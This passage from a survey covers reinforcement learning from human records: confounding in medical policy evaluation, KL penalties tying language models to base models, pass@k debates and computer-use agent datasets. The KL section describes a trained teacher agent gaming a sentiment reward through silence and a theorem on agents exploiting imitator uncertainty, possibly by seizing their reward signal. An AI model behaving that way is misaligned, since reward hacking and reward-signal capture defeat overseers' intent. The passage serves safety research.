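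By this measure the learned policy beat the doctors. Rhee then removed severity from the reward. A separate model forecast each patient's disability from 743 features, excluding treatment, and the new reward depended only on the difference between the forecast and the actual outcome. A patient with a forecast of 4 who ended at 3 now received a positive reward, while one with a forecast of 1 who ended at 1 received zero. Under the original reward, the second patient would have scored much higher than the first.

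| Basis of the reward | Apparent gain over doctors | Gain with severity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 (p = 0.001) | −0.0004 (p = 0.843) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gain or loss at least this large if the two policies were equally good. Every apparent gain had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but none did once severity was removed. The gains were also tiny. Even +0.0101 is only 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale.

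The estimate of +0.0101 had also passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders, with an E-value of 18.37. This figure can't be compared with the E-value of about 1.46 for the OVISS study of vasopressin, because Rhee had no standard way to turn a difference in policy value into a risk ratio and used exp(gain / standard error). That number grows as an estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same. Under other assumptions about the standard error, the E-value rose to 36 or 302.

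### How far the correction can be trusted

With perfect learning and evaluation, subtracting the forecast would not change the gain, because a patient's forecast is the same whichever policy treats them and is subtracted equally from both policies' scores. The gain fell, which suggests that the original analysis had adjusted poorly for severity. One possible reason is that the policy used only 421 features, which left out some of the patient information the forecasting model used.

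The correction could also have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that the correction absorbs at most 27% of a true treatment effect, which would raise the corrected gain of +0.0033 only to about +0.0045. But the paper describes its features inconsistently. It says the larger set was available at admission, yet lists disability at discharge and length of stay among the features removed to make the smaller set. If the forecast used disability at discharge, it would have subtracted any benefit that had appeared by then, and the 27% limit would not cover that loss.

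Other evidence points away from a large benefit. In an earlier comparison using a common reward, none of the five families of learning methods beat the doctors. A direct analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat strokes caused by a blocked artery in any of the three treatment comparisons. The study is good evidence that an impressive p-value can depend on how researchers define the reward, but weaker evidence about how severity produced the gain.

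### Why the bias flatters the policy

Confounding by severity usually makes treatment look harmful, as in the opening example. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis system whose reward penalized high organ-failure scores. The system learned to treat the sickest patients less aggressively. Its developers thought this was because the data contained too few severe cases. Critics replied that the severe patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and still had high scores, while the records contained no untreated severe patients to show that doing nothing could be worse.

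In the stroke registry, the bias made the learned policy look better than the doctors. Rhee attributes the reversal to the reward, which reflected how ill patients were at the start.

The same records can produce both effects, as in the sepsis example, where withholding drugs looked better than the doctors' policy. In the opening example, the drug looks harmful, and never giving it appears to cut the death rate from 25% to 16%, although withholding it would save nobody. A learner searches for the policy with the highest score, so it tends to find whichever one the bias favors.

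Among registry patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, those who received anticoagulants had more severe strokes, averaging 6.8 on a standard severity scale compared with 4.2 for the others. Statins were slightly more common in groups with milder strokes. A policy could therefore look better than it was by withholding anticoagulants or adding statins. Statins were involved in 57% of the learned policy's disagreements with doctors, but the reward tests alone are not enough to confirm that its gain came from these differences in severity.

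### A six-step checklist

Rhee turned the experience into a checklist for similar studies:

1. Confirm the result with fitted Q-evaluation. In this registry, the learning algorithm's own value estimates were 5 to 131 times too high by comparison.
2. Check that the effective sample size for importance sampling is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result.
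4. Remove the patient's starting condition from the reward and evaluate again.
5. Repeat the comparison with a causal method that does not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the result holds across subgroups.

The stroke study itself failed the sample-size check, at 0.21%. Rhee also applied the list to three well-known papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation or the last three checks. These omissions are gaps in the papers' evidence, but they don't show that the policies were bad. The list comes from one registry, and nobody has yet validated it on others.

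Removing severity from the reward also works only if the records include severity. When they do not, researchers have to reason about what might be missing.

### Different explanations for the same records

In the opening example, suppose the records show only who received the drug and who died. At least three explanations fit them exactly:

| Explanation | Deaths if nobody gets the drug | Deaths if everybody does |
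|---|---|---|
| Patients are alike and the drug is harmful | 16% | 34% |
| Severity is hidden and the drug is useless | 25% | 25% |
| Severity is hidden and the drug saves lives | 32.5% | 22% |

Suppose doctors give the lifesaving drug to 20% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones, as before. Without the drug, 5% of mild patients and 60% of severe ones die. With it, the rates fall to 2% and 42%. The records again show 170 deaths among the 500 treated patients and 80 among the 500 untreated.

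*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for sequences of decisions. It constructs pairs of worlds that produce identical data but in which a new policy has different values. The gap between those values grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and even infinite data would not close it. Researchers can still calculate a range of possible values if they assume a limit on how much the hidden factors matter.

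### Putting a limit on hidden factors

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, express this limit as a number, Γ (gamma). Take two patients with identical records but different hidden factors. The assumption is that

(odds that the first is treated) / (odds that the second is treated) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, hidden factors don't affect treatment. If Γ is 2, they can at most double the odds of treatment. For example, doctors might treat one patient with probability 59% and the other with probability 41%, because the odds are then about 1.41 and 0.71, the first about twice the second. If they treat one with probability 50%, the other's probability can be anywhere from 33% to 67%. In the opening example, the odds were 4 for severe patients and 0.25 for mild ones, so Γ was 16.

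When the outcome is either survival or death, the limit on treatment also means that the treated and untreated patients' odds of dying without the drug can differ by a factor of at most Γ. In the example, 16% of untreated patients died, so their odds of dying were 0.19. With Γ = 2, the treated patients' odds of dying without the drug could have been as high as 0.38, or a 28% chance. If nobody receives the drug, the worst-case death rate is the average of the two halves, 22%. The other limits are derived in the same way.

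| Assumed Γ | Deaths if nobody gets the drug | Deaths if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 12% to 22% | 27% to 42% |
| 4 | 10% to 30% | 23% to 51% |
| 16 | 9% to 46% | 19% to 62% |

At Γ = 2 the drug still looks harmful, because the two ranges do not overlap. They meet at about Γ = 2.7, and beyond that the records no longer show which choice is better. The true figure of 25% lies outside both ranges at Γ = 2, so an analyst who assumed too small a limit would be confidently wrong. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends not trusting an evaluation with a wide range until new data resolve the confounding. A narrow range is reassuring only if the assumed limit is realistic, and Namkoong and colleagues say that choosing the limit takes expert knowledge, such as advice from the doctors who made the decisions.

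Their own method handles a sequence of decisions in which hidden factors affect only one decision, at a known time. They tested it on simulated sepsis patients, comparing policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. When they generated data with Γ = 5, the method could still show that giving antibiotics was better for assumed limits on Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound could no longer show this at 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, standard evaluation ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher, even though Γ was only 2. The new bounds showed that hidden factors could explain that plan's apparent advantage.

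If hidden factors affect every decision, even a small influence on each one can make an evaluation badly wrong. In an example adapted from the paper, half of patients will recover and half will not, whatever doctors do. At each of ten decisions, doctors treat those who will recover with probability 59% and the others with probability 41%, so Γ is 2. Among patients treated all ten times, those who recover outnumber the rest by (√2)¹⁰, or 32 to 1. The recovery rate therefore appears to be 97% with constant treatment and 3% with none, when the true rate for both is 50%.

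### Penalizing actions whose value is ambiguous

Sensitivity bounds test an existing policy. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) instead try to account for hidden factors while learning the policy, in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*. Ordinary pessimism guards against errors from scarce data, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes, but confounding can mislead a learner even about actions that are common in the data.

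The delphic method trains 10 to 15 models on the same records, each with different assumptions about the hidden factor. Every model estimates the value of each action, and the method subtracts a penalty from the ordinary estimate:

adjusted value = ordinary value − λ × variance of the models' estimates,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the models agree, the penalty is close to zero. If they fit the records equally well but disagree about an action, the agent becomes reluctant to take it.

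The three explanations of the drug records can stand in for the models. Under them, survival would be 84%, 75% and 67.5% without the drug, and 66%, 75% and 78% with it. If the ordinary value is the average, it slightly favors withholding the drug, by 75.5 to 73. The variances are 45.5 and 26, so subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 0.2, gives adjusted values of 66.4 and 67.8, and the agent gives the drug. But this result depends on which explanations the models cover. Without the third, in which the drug saves lives, the averages are 79.5 and 70.5 and the penalties are equal, so the agent withholds the drug.

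Pace and colleagues first tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, some of whom had unrecorded diabetes. It did better than standard methods, especially when diabetes strongly influenced treatment. Disagreement among the models was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose simulated effects depended on diabetes.

They then used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays in Bern, Switzerland. To create confounders they could check, they hid recorded information such as age, weight and diagnosis during training, then restored it for off-policy evaluation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the margins of error are about one point.

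| Information hidden in training | Behavior cloning | Standard offline method | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 items | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Whether the patient had surgery | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Nothing | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The team added its penalty to the standard method, a pessimistic algorithm, so comparing the two isolates the penalty's effect fairly well. Hiding all 14 items lowered the standard method's score by 8.9 points, and the penalty recovered 2.9 of them. The penalty did not help when the team hid nothing. These scores still depend on the assumption that the restored records contain everything important, and Pace and colleagues acknowledge that real records leave out much that influences doctors.

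Six doctors from Switzerland and the United Kingdom also rated the policies' choices for 45 invented patient histories on which the policies disagreed. They compared an action from the delphic or standard method with one from behavior cloning, without knowing which policy had produced which. They generally preferred the delphic method's actions when much of the patient information had been hidden in training, but preferred behavior cloning, which stays closer to normal practice, when less was hidden. The ratings are modest support, since the sample was small and the doctors were judging expected outcomes for invented patients.

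### What requires an assumption or an experiment

Other methods replace the missing information with different assumptions. If the records contain a stand-in for the hidden factor, a learner can adjust for it, and *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this worked in simulated dosing problems. Kausik and colleagues consider a factor that stays fixed throughout a patient's treatment, as a genetic condition does. They show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm can group patients by how their illness develops and then estimate a policy's value correctly. Neither method helps if its assumptions are wrong, and researchers often can't tell from the records that they are.

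Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a medical policy in six steps:

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the situations, actions and rewards make clinical sense? |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison at all? |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes in the assumptions? |
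| Prospective study | Does the policy help when people use it? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? |

The stroke policy's estimate was no longer positive under stress testing. Setting bounds on hidden factors is another form of stress testing. The delphic penalty applies earlier, during training, but Zhao warns that cautious algorithms "cannot repair unidentified causal effects". A large registry doesn't guarantee useful evidence either, because millions of records can include almost no examples of a rare treatment in a rare kind of patient.

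Zhao recommends moving toward live use in stages, starting with silent trials in which the system makes recommendations that nobody sees. These trials can expose technical faults and disagreements with doctors, but they cannot show whether the new policy would have helped patients, who still receive their usual treatment. Finding that out requires changing treatment, ideally at random.

For the drug in the opening example, a trial could decide by coin toss which of 1,000 patients are treated, so that severity no longer influences the choice. The death rate would be about 18 points higher with the drug if it is harmful, the same if it is useless, and 10.5 points lower if it saves lives. Chance would typically shift that difference by about 3 points, so the trial would probably show which explanation is right. A million more records from the same doctors would not help, because they would still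 fit all three explanations equally well.

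## Language models held close to human text during reinforcement learning

The largest collections of human records that developers use are text. A language model starts as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token, or piece of a word, in text written mostly by people. This is behavior cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. When developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, the base model becomes the prior policy, and many have added a KL penalty for moving away from it.

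Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the penalty matters even for ordinary quality, because maximizing the reward alone makes the model's output collapse into a narrow, degenerate range. With the penalty, training amounts to updating a belief about what text should look like, starting from the base model and using the reward as evidence.

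The penalty also seems to offer some safety. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* retells an old story about a person in a wheelchair who asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. The machine gets her out by blowing up the building. The post reports an impression that game-playing programs of the 2010s often failed in this way and that language models seldom do, and it asks how much of the difference comes from staying close to a model of human behavior. People would carry the mother out through the front door, so a model held close to human behavior should do the same.

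The penalty, measured in nats when using natural logarithms, is larger for actions the base model rarely takes. An agent that always does something the base model does once in 22,000 times incurs a penalty of 10 nats, which rises to 20 nats if the base model does it once in 485 million times.

Someone who replied to the post doubts that this protects against much. They think the penalty mostly works from sentence to sentence and keeps the text from turning into gibberish. A model could still write well-formed paragraphs that conclude it should cheat on its task.

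### Close to the imitation, far from the people

A more basic difficulty is that developers have only a model trained to imitate the human policy, not the policy itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent kept close to that model can still depart from human behavior.

Let h be the people's policy, p the base model and q the policy after reinforcement learning. Training the base model makes KL(h‖p) small, and the penalty keeps KL(q‖p) small. Developers also want KL(q‖h) to be small, but the first two don't guarantee this because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do obey it, so two houses that are each within a mile of the same shop are within two miles of each other.

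Suppose people (h) never mix bleach with vinegar, but a clone trained to imitate them (p) does so with probability 0.005. The clone is still an excellent imitation, with KL(h‖p) of only about 0.005. If reinforcement learning leaves the clone unchanged, the resulting policy (q) has a KL(q‖p) of zero, but KL(q‖h) is infinite because q sometimes does what people never do. If the reward happened to favor the mixture, an agent allowed a KL(q‖p) of up to 1 nat could raise the probability of mixing the two from 0.5% to about 30%.

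### Little constraint in new situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that even an ideal imitator has this problem. Their imitator treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of how people behave. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The weight then shifts toward the programs that best predict the records.

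Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the reward function and E an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that when E happens, then for any level of reward v below the maximum, some policy q expects to earn more than v and satisfies

KL(q‖p) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p(history))] / log 2.

Here p(history) is the probability the imitator assigned to everything so far, and d is a small constant for the code that does the planning. The last K term is hard to interpret, but a suitable choice of v can make it smaller. The bound holds no matter how careful the people were.

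The proof builds the policy as follows:

1. Take any program that explains the human records.
2. Write a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues near-maximal reward.
3. The twin needs only a few extra instructions. Call their length Δ bits.
4. Because E has never happened, both programs have predicted the records equally well. The imitator therefore cannot rule the twin out, and twins of this kind keep at least 2^−Δ of its total weight.
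5. Once E happens, the agent acts as the twin would, and pays at most Δ log 2 nats for doing so.

If Δ were 20 bits, the twins would hold about a millionth of the weight, and the switch would add about 14 nats of divergence. This increase happens only once, so over 10,000 tokens it averages 0.0014 nats per token, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

More human data barely helps, because it only covers the simplest events that were missing before, and the agent then has to wait for a slightly more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data is added, the complexity of the simplest event still missing grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

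The robot arms that learned slowly had priors that were overconfident away from the demonstrations. Here the imitator's uncertainty is justified, but the reward-seeking agent exploits it. The resulting policy would be welcome if the reward captured everything people care about. Cohen and colleagues instead assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because a capable agent could obtain it by taking control of its own reward signal.

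Replacing the KL penalty with another measure of closeness could make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues also examine a limit on total variation distance, which uses the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio. Under that limit, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the base policy copies people perfectly.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

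The team used Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, to test whether anything similar happens in practice. The base model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained from the same base model wrote the teacher's side. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended at 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty, but no setting worked. A low penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a high penalty kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

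With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. This led the student to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not make silence certain, but it used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely.

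Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few replies, as in the proof. After several silent exchanges, the base model predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. When the researchers allowed longer conversations under the same limit on total divergence, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at a limit of 10 nats and rose at 20, although the average divergence per token was lower.

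The team then had another language model, GPT-3.5, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

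Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from real human behavior, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates humans. They could not measure this distance because nobody can compute the true human probabilities.

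The problem began with the reward, which favored silence. The teacher did not learn silence from the human records, but the base model trained to imitate them made silence likely enough that the teacher could choose it without diverging too far from that model. A tighter limit on divergence led to less damage, so staying close to the base model still gave some protection.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to push an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern. It does not show that high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the researchers say that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event, and at worst its behavior seemed condescending.

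### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a fix that changes how the imitator handles uncertainty, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help.

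Suppose three equally plausible models predict what a human teacher would do next.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ordinary average | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the student | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ask a question | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | | 0.20 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives silence a probability of 0.03, which a reward-seeking agent can increase. The pessimistic imitator gives silence zero probability, so an agent with any finite limit on its KL divergence from that imitator can never choose silence.

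If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the pessimistic probability of an action cannot exceed the true probability. Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is then also within that budget of the demonstrator, so the guarantee does not depend on the triangle inequality, which fails here. The true model stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for discarding models is low enough. Requests for help become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

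Nobody can run this imitator, because it has to weigh every possible program. A developer could approximate it with several trained networks, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and it assumes that they avoid the outcome in question. The imitator would copy any unsafe habit they have, because every plausible model would predict it.

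Some readers of the paper objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. A person might reward a program for curing malaria even if it took some steps no person would take, so judgments about results may extend further than examples of behavior. Others replied that if developers can predict which results people would reward in a new situation, they can probably also predict what normal behavior would be there, though normal behavior isn't necessarily safe.

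One reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal. This would penalize a teacher who never speaks, but it might also penalize a good strategy that people had not thought of.

### Solutions the base model never finds

The pessimistic imitator would avoid soaking the burnt pan for the same reason it avoids silence, and so would miss a useful option. Researchers who train language models to solve problems have been arguing about missing options since 2025. They typically give a reward of 1 when a program confirms that a mathematical answer is right or that code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. They disagree about whether this training finds solutions that the base model would not, or only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

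Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

On a test of two problems, a base model might solve each in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 60% and never solves the second. The trained model's pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, would be 30%, compared with 5% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

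Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. Continued training widened the gap, as these percentages for held-out mathematics problems show.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
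|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' results. The researchers read the successful attempts at 25 hard problems that a base model had solved less than 5% of the time, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. In coding, a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

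The KL penalty was not the main cause, because Yue and colleagues ran the training in the table without one. Adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. They blame the way the prior guides exploration. Random strings of tokens almost never solve a problem, so a language model needs a prior to earn any reward, just as the Minecraft agent did. But departures from the prior usually produce nonsense, and training then makes them even rarer.

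A trained model can lack a solution because the base model never produced it, which may reflect a gap in human text, or because training removed a solution the base model had. The exact KL formula would not cause the second kind of loss, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. Real training can cause it, because it samples only a few attempts at each problem and reinforces whichever correct ones turn up.

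### Replies to the pass@k result

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise the score but keeps narrowing the model's range of answers.

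The researchers followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They then built a method that concentrates training on such problems and measured its pass@256.

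| Test | Base model | Plain reinforcement learning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method clearly prevents losses. The evidence that it adds solutions is weaker, because the only large gain comes from a test of 30 problems, where ten points means three problems. A base model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it, since a model with a 1.2% success rate would fail all 256 attempts about 5% of the time.

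Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, reduced that uncertainty by allowing thousands of attempts on many tests. They examined ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for unusually long. Its developers used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference policy, so the model could drift further than a single fixed reference would allow. Its second version solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the starting model could. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, it succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, it still did better than the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown.

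Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same data set. Training it to imitate example solutions maintained or increased the number of problems it could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. The losses therefore come at least partly from the learning method.

Examples from a stronger model can supply what the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, needed only a few such examples. They start from a flaw in a common training method, which scores each attempt as

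(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Chen and colleagues avoided this by making each failed attempt count against itself.)

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. People's corrections to robot arms also helped most where the robot's own practice had stalled. Because the teacher's solutions contributed to the gain, the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can find alone.

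Training may also bring new solutions within practical reach by making a model more reliable at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each of 40 independent steps right 70% of the time completes all 40 less than once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 13% of attempts.

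Scale may matter too. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters. Early in training it became able to solve more problems, and then over a long phase it became more reliable at solving them. Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from much smaller models and standard training methods, so it does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can discover.

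### KL penalties in 2026

In a paper presented at a 2025 conference, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as tied to a predictive base model by a KL penalty. Several published training recipes no longer include this penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that it is disappearing for agents that use tools. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's team tested a small penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, and found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They left it out of the final recipe.

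Other developers still use a KL penalty for part of training. Tang and colleagues applied one in the first stage of training Ring-Zero, to stabilize training. They then retrained the base model on shortened versions of its best solutions and dropped the penalty, because they thought it would needlessly restrict exploration.

Lambert gives two reasons for the change. Rewards that a program can verify are much harder to exploit than rewards from a model of people's preferences, so developers feel less need to hold the model close to human text. Long tasks have also created a more urgent problem. One piece of software generates the agent's attempts and another trains on them, and small numerical differences between the two build up over many turns. Some attempts also come from a slightly older version of the model. In TMax, training became less stable beyond ten turns, but not below five.

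The newer safeguards deal with that mismatch by comparing the model being trained with the version that produced the attempt, and ignoring tokens on which the two differ too much. This limits how far the model moves in each update, but many small updates can still move it far from human text.

Even without a penalty, a model stays somewhat close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) find that when many policies would solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one with a low KL divergence from the starting model. This happens because the model learns from its own attempts, which mostly resemble what it already does. Staying close helps it keep earlier skills. But this tendency is weaker protection than the strict budget the silent teacher kept to, because nothing enforces it when the reward favors something strange.

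## Computer-using agents trained on recorded tasks

Some language models operate a computer as agents. The agent receives a screenshot or the text of a web page, chooses a click, keystroke or command, and sees the result before choosing again. Developers often train these agents by behavior cloning on recorded tasks, some carried out by people and others by AI models. Only the human records can show that an agent has picked up a human habit directly, but much of the evidence on safety comes from the AI models' records.

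*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public collection of human recordings. The team recruited more than 600 students, contractors and crowd workers, and collected 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Each person installed a program that recorded the screen, mouse, keyboard and a text description of the buttons and menus on display. They also wrote an instruction for each task, such as adding a table with five rows to a slide.

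A single task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals. The team condensed them into an average of 18.6 steps, each pairing a screenshot with an action. For the screenshot, they used a frame from before the pointer began to move. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the correct button, so a network trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is, much as the driving network learned to brake when the brake light was on.

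### What the recordings leave out

OpenCUA's agent can click, type, scroll, drag, wait, and end a task as a success or a failure, but it has no action for asking the user a question. The people who made the recordings had written their own instructions, so they seldom needed to ask questions. They also had little reason to refuse a task. If an instruction was vague, an AI model rewrote it to be more precise and better match the recorded task. The finished examples therefore give an agent little practice at noticing unclear requests.

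The recordings also leave out pauses. Waiting is on the list of actions, but it was recorded rarely or never, since the other actions add up to 100% of those recorded on each operating system, allowing for rounding. Someone who stops to reread a file name before deleting the file leaves the same steps as someone who deletes it at once. *CUA-Suite* (2026) preserves more of this behavior because it has 55 hours of continuous video instead of one screenshot per step, covering about 10,000 tasks that people carried out in 87 professional programs. The video still does not show what the person was checking during a pause.

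Wang and colleagues found that training on screenshots and actions alone gave an agent that completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. They therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning for each step, covering what had changed on the screen, whether an earlier step was a mistake and what to do next. They did not train the agent on steps that Claude judged wrong or redundant. In a test on a smaller model, reasoning that included this kind of reflection raised success from 11.5% to 15.3%.

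OpenCUA's records combine human actions with machine-written reasoning, which is a model's guess at why the person acted. The largest OpenCUA model also learned from 8,000 tasks that AI models carried out.

The choice of tasks and people leaves two more gaps. The team rejected any recording that contained private information, which protected the participants but left the agent with few examples of people handling passwords or bank details carefully. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have missed keyboard shortcuts or scripts that would have done the job faster. Keyboard shortcuts make up only about 2% of the recorded actions, while clicks make up about 60%.

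### Meta's recordings of ordinary work

OpenCUA's participants performed tasks for a data set and could review each recording before submitting it. Logs of ordinary work would show more of what people do when they are busy, including the shortcuts they take. Meta tried to collect such logs in 2026 through its Model Capability Initiative.

According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Meta told its American staff in April that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots on their work computers. The internal announcement, which Business Standard quotes, said AI models were good at research and coding but still had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. When an employee asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied that this was not possible on a company laptop.

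More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program. Some feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and others feared it would help build their replacements. Toohey reports that by early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Then an engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on June 22 that Meta had suspended the program. It was still suspended two months later, and Meta said participation would be optional if the program returned.

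It is not publicly known whether Meta trained a model on the recordings. Business Standard reports that the company has not explained how it used them, and Token Runner found the available accounts contradictory and took no position. So there is no evidence that any agent learned good or bad habits from this program.

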